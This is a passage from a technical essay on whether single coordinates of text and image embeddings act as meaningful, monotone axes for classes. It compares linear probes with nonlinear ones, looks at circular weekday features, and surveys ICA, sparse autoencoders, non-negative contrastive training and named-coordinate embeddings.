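| 64 | 1.3 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| 128 | 1.7 | 77.4% | 79.1% |

Madarász and colleagues take the increase from 1.3 to 1.7 as a sign that the extra 64 coordinates encode nonlinear features. But the gap is only 0.5 in another of their experiments, apparently with the same 64-coordinate design, so a difference of 0.4 could easily be noise. The larger gaps at 32 coordinates and below are more convincing. Fitting 14 classes into a small space leaves fewer directions along which a flat boundary can separate them.

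The gap between logistic regression and the SVM also depended on the encoder's input. With only the periodogram, which shows how strongly the brightness repeats at each period, logistic regression reached 53.8% and the SVM 64.3%. When the encoder also received the brightness measurements, the results were 76.8% and 77.3%. The classes were the same in both cases, so whether a class needs a nonlinear boundary depends on the embedding as well as the class.

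A nonlinear classifier can also miss interactions that exist. On brightness measurements alone, the SVM did 2.2 points worse than logistic regression, which Madarász and colleagues attribute to slight overfitting. Retraining, which Sonthalia and colleagues treat as an upper bound, also did worse than the linear regression on one crowd dataset with only 300 training images.

### What a small gap leaves open

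A small gap supports linear directions, not single coordinates. Logistic regression with no penalty or a squared one makes the same predictions in every rotated basis, as Ng's argument implies. The SVM that Madarász and colleagues used compares two items x and x′ only through

exp(−γ·‖x − x′‖²)

where γ is a constant. Rotations preserve distances, so the SVM's predictions don't change either. If someone rotated all the embeddings at random, both accuracies would stay the same, and so would the gap between them. The gap therefore contains no information about whether the original axes are special.

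The small gaps show that adding products and other nonlinear combinations of coordinates brings little benefit. Nalagatla and colleagues call logistic regression "axis-aligned" and conclude from these gaps that reading each coordinate alone loses nothing. But their probe uses a weighted sum of all the coordinates, which is a direction rather than a single axis, so the best single coordinate could still be much worse than the probe.

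Another of their comparisons is more relevant because it tests a method that, unlike logistic regression, depends on the axes. The method counts how many of a concept's selected coordinates have the expected sign, and a neural network beat it by only 0.0006 to 0.0053 in AUC. But a large group of weakly informative random axes could also produce an excellent count, so this result needs a rotation test too.

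A better test of the axes would be to fit an additive model, with a separate flexible curve for each coordinate, before and after several random rotations. If the model were clearly more accurate on the original coordinates, the axes would be helping to separate effects that otherwise interact. The opposite can also happen. An additive model can't fit the product x_1·x_2 on the original axes but fits it perfectly after a 45-degree rotation.

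Interactions can't be detected on a task that a linear probe already solves almost perfectly. If the probe has an AUC of 0.9992, a perfect nonlinear classifier could add only 0.0008. Nalagatla and colleagues also tried harder negatives, such as food words when the concept was animals, and the average AUC fell to 0.977. They don't report the neural network's results on these negatives, where it would have had more room to improve on the linear probe.

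A small average gap can also hide a large gap in one class. The 1.3 points that Madarász and colleagues found are an average over 14 classes, so they could come from a gap of 18 points in one class and none in the others. For a one-versus-rest decision, the relevant gap is that of the class being decided.

### Matching images with captions

Caption matching is the clearest case in which single coordinates fail. In the dataset that Khorshidi and colleagues built, each image appears in about ten image-caption pairs, half of them correct. An image coordinate has the same value in all of them, so its AUC is 0.5, and the entire image embedding is equally uninformative on its own.

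A caption coordinate that tracks vagueness could weakly predict mismatches if vague captions, such as "a man standing in a room", were chosen as wrong captions more often than specific ones. This would be a flaw in the dataset, and the coordinate would not measure whether a caption fits its image.

A linear probe on the joined embeddings doesn't solve the problem. Its score is a sum of an image part and a caption part:

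z = (w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d) + (v_1·y_1 + … + v_d·y_d) + b

Here x is the image embedding and y is the caption embedding. When the probe compares two captions for one image, the image adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. The probe therefore ranks the two captions in the same order for every image.

The smallest example has one coordinate for the image and one for the caption, each 1 for indoor scenes and −1 for outdoor scenes. A caption matches if the two coordinates are equal, and all four combinations are equally common. Each coordinate alone has an AUC of 0.5 for predicting a match, and so does every weighted sum of the two. But their product is 1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch.

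SigLIP's own score consists of such products:

z = t·(x_1·y_1 + x_2·y_2 + … + x_d·y_d) + b

where t and b are learned constants and t is positive. The slope of the score along the image coordinate x_j is t·y_j. Raising x_j therefore raises the score for captions with a positive y_j and lowers it for captions with a negative one. If y_j is positive for half of the captions, the sign consistency of x_j is 0.5. With two classes, the sigmoid preserves these reversals.

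The products x_j·y_j can themselves be good axes. SigLIP's score is linear in them, with the same positive weight on each. An auditor could then see which products contributed most to a match, although rotating both embeddings would change the individual products without changing their sum.

This also makes the monotone image coordinate that Khorshidi and colleagues report for captions hard to interpret. Their method has little chance of finding the right products. It can multiply only coordinates from the same view, and if coordinates were assigned at random to four views of similar size, only about a quarter of image coordinates would share a view with their caption partner. If the method that builds the views scores each coordinate's relevance separately, it rates all image coordinates as equally useless. The chosen formula also uses only 34 coordinates, so it can contain at most 17 matching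 image–caption pairs, compared with 1,152 in SigLIP's score.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found a different obstacle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Using new or existing sparse autoencoders trained on the models' activations, they grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at their shape. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did the same in another.

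Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. A circle can't be split this way because its two coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, if one is 0.62, the other must be 0.78 or −0.78. They still regard the circle as linear in the sense that it lies in a plane in the activation space.

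Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero:

| Day | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A linear classifier can pick out any one day. For example, Tuesday scores 1 along the direction that points to it and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates it from the other six days. Neither coordinate alone can separate Tuesday, which ties with Sunday for second place on x (AUC 0.75) and ranks second on y (AUC 0.83).

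Monday has the highest x value and the middle y value, with three days above it and three below. In a linear softmax that scores each day at 10 times the input's projection onto that day's direction, Monday's probability at x = 1 peaks at y = 0. It is 0.96 there and 0.46 at both y = −0.5 and y = 0.5. A separate logistic classifier for Monday could instead give y a weight of zero, so that y has no effect on Monday's probability.

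In a real embedding, the circle wouldn't line up with two coordinates. If its plane had a random orientation, every coordinate would show the circle from a different angle. Each day would be highest on about a seventh of the 768 coordinates and lowest on another seventh, or about 219 in total. On the other 549, the day would be in the middle, and its softmax probability would rise and then fall as the coordinate increased. With twelve months instead of seven days, each month would be highest or lowest on only about 128 coordinates.

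These 219 coordinates would be weak axes. A circle of radius r spread over 768 coordinates has an amplitude of only about 0.05·r in each, and the highest day can exceed the next highest by at most 38% of that. Variation unrelated to weekdays could easily hide so small a difference in one coordinate, but a linear probe can combine all of them.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether positions between the days of the week mean anything. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, close to the 51 degrees of an even circle. Adding a time of day, as in "It was 9 pm on Monday", moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees towards the next or previous day. Unrelated additions such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters with few in between.

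Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle at an early layer. The model's later activations and predictions changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, so the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous scale. In prompts that asked for an hour, moving activations along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour. Moving them in the direction that separates early from late times, with the circle's component removed, shifted the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day mostly outside the circle.

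This matters for effect curves because the parts of the curves between days cover activations that the model rarely produces. It also limits slope-based measures. If the output barely changes near each real item and jumps in between, the slopes at real items poorly predict what happens when a coordinate moves far enough to reach another day.

Both studies examined activations inside language models, not the output of text encoders. It is unknown whether ModernBERT's embeddings contain similar circles, but if they do, the geometry would cause the same difficulty.

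### Other classes that single coordinates miss

In relational tasks such as matching captions, detecting paraphrases, or deciding whether a passage answers a question, the label describes how two items fit together. The difficulty arises when an encoder processes the two items separately, because no layer has access to both and the classifier has to compare them. An encoder that processes both items together can compare them itself and could represent the result along a single direction.

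A monotone relationship doesn't fit classes in the middle of an ordered range, even when the range isn't circular. For example, Sonthalia and colleagues found directions that rank faces by age fairly well, but the probability that a person is middle-aged should rise and then fall along such a direction. The same applies to the probability that a review has three stars, along a direction that ranks reviews from one star to five.

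Comparing linear and nonlinear classifiers can miss cases where a class's probability rises and then falls along a coordinate. A softmax with linear scores already produces this hump for a class whose weight on the coordinate lies between those of the other classes, such as middle-aged between young and old, so a nonlinear classifier might do no better. A separate logistic classifier for the middle-aged would fail along this coordinate because its probability can only rise or only fall. The linear baseline should therefore match the decision under study.

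A linear probe can still fail when a class is made up of separate clusters. On the circle formed by the days of the week, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five days because they are neighbours, but no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. A linear probe could learn that class only if other parts of the embedding also distinguished the days.

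In a real example, logistic regression identified only 47.8% of young stellar objects, the lowest share of the 14 classes in the study by Madarász and colleagues. Some of these objects vary periodically like rotating stars, some burst like cataclysmic variables (close pairs of stars that flare up), and others dim irregularly. The encoder places each object near the class it resembles, so young stellar objects are scattered across the embedding.

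Broad categories may have the same problem because they merge several narrower classes. The SVM's advantage over logistic regression rose from 1.3 to 2.1 points when Madarász and colleagues grouped the 14 classes into four, but fell to 0.8 when they merged only three closely related classes. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a broad category can occupy several separate regions. An auditor who suspects this could cluster the members of the class and test each cluster against the non-members, since a coordinate that looks useless for the whole class may be a good axis for one of its clusters.

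## When a coordinate can be given a meaning

A coordinate can raise the probability of a class for every item without representing anything a person could name. Suppose a classifier of newsgroup posts uses a coordinate that raises the probability of "hockey" and lowers the probabilities of "medicine", "space" and "cryptography". An auditor might call it the hockey coordinate or a science-to-sport axis, but its effects on the classes don't show whether either name is right.

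When raising a coordinate makes one class more likely and the other three less likely, the three decreases may occur only because probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose a post has probabilities of 0.2 for hockey, 0.4 for medicine, 0.3 for space and 0.1 for cryptography. If the coordinate raises hockey's score by 1 and leaves the other scores alone, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.07. The three rivals shrink by the same factor, so medicine is still a third more likely than space. In a softmax with linear scores, this happens whenever the rivals all have the same weight on the coordinate, which then only separates hockey from the rest. If their weights differ, the coordinate also separates some of the rivals from each other, so "hockey" is an incomplete name for it.

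### Testing a name

A natural first step in interpreting a coordinate is to look at the items with the highest and lowest values on it. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué did this for words in *Sparser is better* (2023). In word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector, the words with the highest values on the strongest coordinate for "insulin" were "scalar", "tablespoon", "vesicular" and "dystrophy". The same coordinate was the strongest for "mint" and "oxygen". In SPINE, which converts such vectors into longer ones that are mostly zeros, the top words on one of the strongest coordinates for "mint" were "onion", "basil", "yogurt" and "coriander".

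Extreme items can mislead, however. Suppose hockey posts make up 5% of 7,532 posts, hockey and non-hockey posts are each normally distributed along the coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, and the hockey average is higher by 1. The AUC is then 0.76, and the share of hockey posts rises steadily along the whole coordinate, so the coordinate is perfectly monotone for hockey. But only about nine of the roughly 18 posts more than three standard deviations above the non-hockey average are about hockey. A person who read those 18 might reject the coordinate.

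A coordinate's name should also predict which new items score high on it. One can test this by having people mark the unseen posts that fit the name, then computing the coordinate's AUC for separating those posts from the rest. If the name is "hockey", the new posts should include near misses, such as posts about baseball and figure skating. If the coordinate is just as high for baseball posts, "sport" is a better name.

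*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a coordinate serves one class or many by computing the share of its active items that belong to the most common class. This works well for coordinates that are usually zero. An ordinary coordinate is almost never exactly zero, so one has to choose a threshold for "active" and compute the share separately at the high and low ends. The hockey coordinate, for example, might have one class at the top and three at the bottom.

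The last test is whether other people see the same theme. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, used a word intruder test. Annotators saw four words from one end of a coordinate and a fifth that ranked high on a different coordinate, and had to pick the odd word out. For the 512 coordinates of word2vec, tested at both ends, three annotators found the intruder in 31% of cases on average, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

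Agreement among annotators isn't enough to show that a coordinate has a meaning, because people can share an impression of a theme that has nothing to do with the coordinate. All three annotators picked the right intruder in 9% of the word2vec cases, but in 12% they agreed on the same wrong word.

If the original coordinates fail these tests, one can change the axes afterwards, train an encoder whose axes must separate content, or define each coordinate's meaning before computing it.

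### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes along which the data are as far from normally distributed as possible. It first shifts and rescales the data so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. They stay that way after any rotation, so correlations can't determine which rotation to use. But sums of independent quantities are closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves. If two independent sources each have an excess kurtosis of 10, an axis halfway between them has an excess kurtosis of 5. Rotating the axes until the data along them are as non-normal as possible therefore recovers the sources, if independent sources exist.

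With ICA, Musil and Mareček's annotators found the intruder in 42% of cases. The language model GPT-3.5 found it in 46% of cases with ICA, 28% with the original coordinates and 27% with principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Musil and Mareček put the highest achievable score at about 50%, because most components have a theme at only one end. Lucky guesses at the other end would raise it to about 60%. The annotators scored below that, so many components still had no theme that people could recognise.

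About 70% of the components were one-sided, with most words near zero and a small group far from zero in one direction. One-sided components suit a one-versus-rest decision, where the rest need not have anything in common. If the posts with low values were a random mixture, that would also be a reason to prefer the label "hockey" to "from science to sport".

One-sided components also work well when multiplied together. Musil and Mareček multiplied a component for sound by one for animals, and the words with the highest products included "growl", "barking" and "purr". If neither component is ever negative, raising one can never lower the product. With ordinary coordinates it can, because the other coordinate may be negative.

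Other comparisons also favour changing the axes. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) reports that ICA axes had more consistent top words than principal components and two other choices of axes. It used an automatic version of the intruder test, which divides the intruder's distance from the top words by the distances among those words, according to *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024). For images, *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) shows that a rotation called varimax turned mixed groups of top images into coherent ones.

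ICA is an invertible linear map when all the components are kept, so it does not reduce the accuracy of an unpenalised linear probe. In practice, people often keep far fewer. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied ICA to 25 current text encoders and got the clearest results with 32 or 64 components. With more components, they found no clear signal or the algorithm failed to converge, which they attribute to their small, uniform datasets. With 32 components, the difference between English sentences and their French translations was concentrated in a few components for one encoder but not for another.

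### Sparse autoencoders

ICA can't produce more axes than the embedding has coordinates. A sparse autoencoder can. It computes a long list of features z from an embedding x and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(W·(x − b)) and x̂ = V·z + b

Training adjusts W, V and b to make x̂ close to x while keeping most features at zero. Each feature measures the embedding along one direction and is zero below a threshold, so it can be a monotone axis for a class. However, that direction is not one of the original embedding's coordinates.

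*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how consistently each feature responds to a single theme. The study rescales a feature's values to run from 0 to 1, then averages the similarity of DINOv2 embeddings over all pairs of images, weighting each pair by the product of the two images' feature values. At the last layer of CLIP, OpenAI's encoder for images and captions, the best original coordinate scored 0.01. The best feature scored 0.57 in an autoencoder with as many features as the layer has coordinates, and 1.00 in one with 64 times as many.

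In 1,000 questions, people chose which of two sets of images was more focused, and their choice agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The score is almost certain to be low for an ordinary coordinate. Suppose 5% of the images form a class, and the rescaled coordinate averages 0.9 for them and 0.5 for the other images, with no overlap. The coordinate separates the class perfectly, but pairs from within the class receive only about 0.7% of the total weight, so they would add less than 0.01 to the score even if their images were identical. CLIP's coordinates score 0.01, which shows that they are active for nearly everything, but a coordinate with that score could still have a clear theme among its top images.

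The score also depends on the encoder used to compute the similarities. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found higher scores with encoders whose embeddings all point in similar directions, because even unrelated images then have high similarity.

Tests on unseen items are more convincing. For each of 153 word concepts in Gemma 3-4B, Nalagatla and colleagues used 80% of the words to choose the best autoencoder feature. On the remaining words, these features had an average AUC of 0.971. They also compared autoencoder features with their own sign-based concepts on four collections of documents, with classes such as news topics, occupations and languages. For each class, they ranked the features on training documents, fitted a logistic probe to the top k, and measured accuracy on new documents.

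| Features used (k) | Sparse autoencoder | Sign-based concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.936 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

So a single autoencoder feature can be a good axis for a class of documents. Each sign-based concept in the right-hand column is a group of coordinates, so that column isn't evidence about single coordinates. Nalagatla and colleagues did not include the best single coordinate in this comparison.

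They attribute the gap at k = 1 to their concepts detecting types of words. No single concept stands for "sports article", so a probe has to add up several. The size of the gap also depends on the setup. On two of the collections, it shrank from 5.9 points to 1.8 when they measured signs relative to the average over running text instead of isolated words. At an earlier layer, with all four collections, it was 0.2 points.

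Sparse autoencoders lose some information because they don't rebuild the embedding exactly. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Prisma, an existing sparse autoencoder for CLIP. Accuracy on ImageNet, using captions as the class descriptions, fell from 68.8% with the original embeddings to 67.5% with the rebuilt ones. On one set of word pairs, similarities from SPINE, another autoencoder, had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings, compared with 0.72 for word2vec.

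### Training with non-negative coordinates

Contrastive training, which SigLIP also uses, makes matching items similar and other items dissimilar. It depends only on dot products, so it can leave the axes arbitrary. Wang and colleagues change this by applying a ReLU to the encoder's output, so that no coordinate is negative.

The reason this works takes one line. If x and y have no negative coordinates and are at right angles, then

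x_1·y_1 + x_2·y_2 + … + x_d·y_d = 0

and since no term is negative, every term must be zero, so each coordinate is nonzero for at most one of the two items. Without the restriction, terms can cancel. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles although they share both coordinates.

Training pushes the dot product of unrelated items towards zero but rarely all the way. A small dot product still limits how large a coordinate can be for both items, because no single term can exceed the total. If the dot product is 0.1 and a coordinate is 0.5 for one item, it can be at most 0.2 for the other.

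Wang and colleagues also prove what the best embedding looks like in an ideal case. They assume that matching training items always come from the same hidden class, that each hidden class has at least one item belonging to it alone, and that there are as many coordinates as hidden classes. Up to the order and scale of the coordinates, the only solution is then

x_c = P(c | item) / √P(c)

where P(c) is the share of class c in the data. Each coordinate is a rescaled one-versus-rest probability, so the probability rises along it in a straight line. If c makes up 4% of the items, a coordinate value of 2.5 means a probability of 0.5. The hidden classes need not match anyone's labels, though. A label such as "dog" might cover several of them, perhaps one for each breed, and its probability would be a weighted sum of their coordinates.

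Real encoders only approximate this. In the experiments, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for a typical image, and the images with nonzero values on a given coordinate came from the same class more often than with ordinary training. But in one run, 86 of 512 coordinates were zero for every image.

The restriction did not reduce accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, a linear probe on the 2,048 non-negative outputs reached 68.9%, compared with 66.8% after ordinary contrastive training. The restriction did make the coordinates less redundant. Keeping only a random quarter of them lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 0.6 points for the ordinary encoder, as one would expect if each coordinate carried different information. Keeping only the quarter with the highest average activity did not lower accuracy.

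Later work extends the idea to larger systems. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) applies non-negative training and a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's embeddings and finds that the autoencoder's features are much sparser than those from non-negative training. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) adds a non-negative contrastive loss to a sparse autoencoder, which left fewer features permanently at zero.

Qin and colleagues trained a non-negative version of CLIP from scratch on 2.2 billion image–caption pairs. In smaller trials, adding only the ReLU had reduced accuracy, but adding coordinates as well made up for the loss. The final model has 55,296 coordinates, of which 0.66% are active for a typical input. Average accuracy on six image classification tests rose from 75.1% to 75.6%, although on ImageNet it fell from 78.0% to 77.1%. Retrieval accuracy fell more. The right caption ranked first for 59.9%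 of images, down from 62.7%, and the right image ranked first for 43.7% of captions, down from 45.5%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model mainly represents an image's main subject, while the captions in the retrieval test often mention several.

### Naming the coordinates in advance

One can also choose each coordinate's meaning in advance. In a question-based embedding, each coordinate is a language model's answer to a fixed question about the text, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The question "Is the text about ice hockey?" would give a hockey coordinate by definition, provided that the model answers correctly. Because such a coordinate has only two values, its average effect can't change direction partway along the axis and is always monotone. The effect can still reverse from one text to another because of interactions with other coordinates.

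Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, use example texts instead of questions. They start from about 6.8 million sentences and repeatedly pick the one farthest from those already chosen, until they have 200 or 500 "anchors". Each coordinate of a new text is the cosine similarity between its ordinary embedding and that of one anchor. Each coordinate is therefore the projection of the text's ordinary embedding, scaled to length 1, onto a fixed direction.

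The table compares these embeddings with AngIE, the ordinary encoder that supplied the similarities for this version of LDIR. The similarity score is 100 times Spearman's ρ between the embedding's similarities and human ratings. The retrieval score, also out of 100, is higher when relevant texts appear nearer the top of the results.

| Embedding | Coordinates | Similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
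| AngIE | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 |
| Questions (CQG-MBQA) | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 |
| Questions (QAEmb-MBQA) | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 |
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 |

Giving coordinates names lowers performance much more in retrieval than in judging similarity. The size of the drop also depends on the encoder. When Wang, Shen and Huang built LDIR on a retrieval version of ModernBERT, the retrieval score fell from 50.8 to 35.8. Opitz and colleagues suggest that question-based embeddings fall short because it is hard to find questions that work for all kinds of text.

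Anchors are also less clear than questions, as Wang, Shen and Huang acknowledge. One of their examples is "It's not advisable to eat at 9 PM." A text could be similar to this sentence because it is about food, gives advice or mentions a time. An anchor coordinate has a definition, but an auditor would still have to test which features of a text raise it.

### The cost of forcing monotonicity

None of these methods guarantees that a class's probability is monotone in each coordinate. Some networks guarantee monotonicity, but usually between their inputs and outputs. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) use networks with a learned curve on every connection. They allow only rising curves and positive weights, so every output coordinate never falls as any input grows.

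They prove a limit on what this costs. Suppose a smooth encoder with N coordinates places each group of items in a dataset inside its own ball, separate from the others. If k of its coordinates are not monotone in the inputs, a monotone encoder with N + k coordinates, at most 2N, can separate the same groups. The proof splits each non-monotone coordinate into a rising part and a falling part. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example,

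x² = (x² + 2x) − 2x

and both x² + 2x and 2x rise over the whole range. An encoder that outputs these two numbers contains the same information as one that outputs x².

This shows that a suitable encoder exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. On four datasets, the monotone networks needed at most about twice as many coordinates as unrestricted networks to match their accuracy, and on one dataset they needed no more. They were also better at recovering the three quantities that controlled a set of artificial images, in which every pixel depended monotonically on those quantities. Words have no natural ordering from low to high, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to a text encoder such as ModernBERT.

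Adding negated coordinates to an embedding can make a class score monotone in every coordinate, but it doesn't make the coordinates any more meaningful. Any smooth score over a bounded range is a difference I(x) − D(x) of two functions that rise in every coordinate. If we add −x_1, …, −x_d to the embedding, −D(x) becomes a rising function of these new coordinates, so the score is monotone in all 2d coordinates. But raising x_j also lowers −x_j, so an auditor still doesn't know whether the class score will rise or fall.

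### Directions from word pairs and ratings

Someone who already knows which property to look for doesn't need special axes. For example, one can find a direction for danger by subtracting the vectors of safe words such as "harmless" from those of dangerous words such as "deadly" and averaging the differences. A word's projection onto this direction then gives its position on the danger scale. The direction rotates with the embedding, so the choice of axes doesn't matter.

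Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tested such directions for properties like the danger of animals and the cost of clothing. They measured how often a direction put two words in the same order as human ratings did. With 300-coordinate GloVe embeddings, directions from word pairs were right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for random scores. Directions fitted only to human ratings were right 54% of the time, probably because most categories had about 50 words, too few to determine 300 weights. Combining the word pairs with the ratings raised accuracy to 80%.

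This method passes several of the tests of meaning because the property is named before the direction is built, and the evaluation uses human ratings of new words. However, someone has to think of the property first. If a hockey classifier relied on post length or on a phrase in the post's signature, a direction for "sport" would not reveal it. An auditor could discover such a property by reading the top items of an independent component or an autoencoder feature, and could then build a direction for it from labelled examples.
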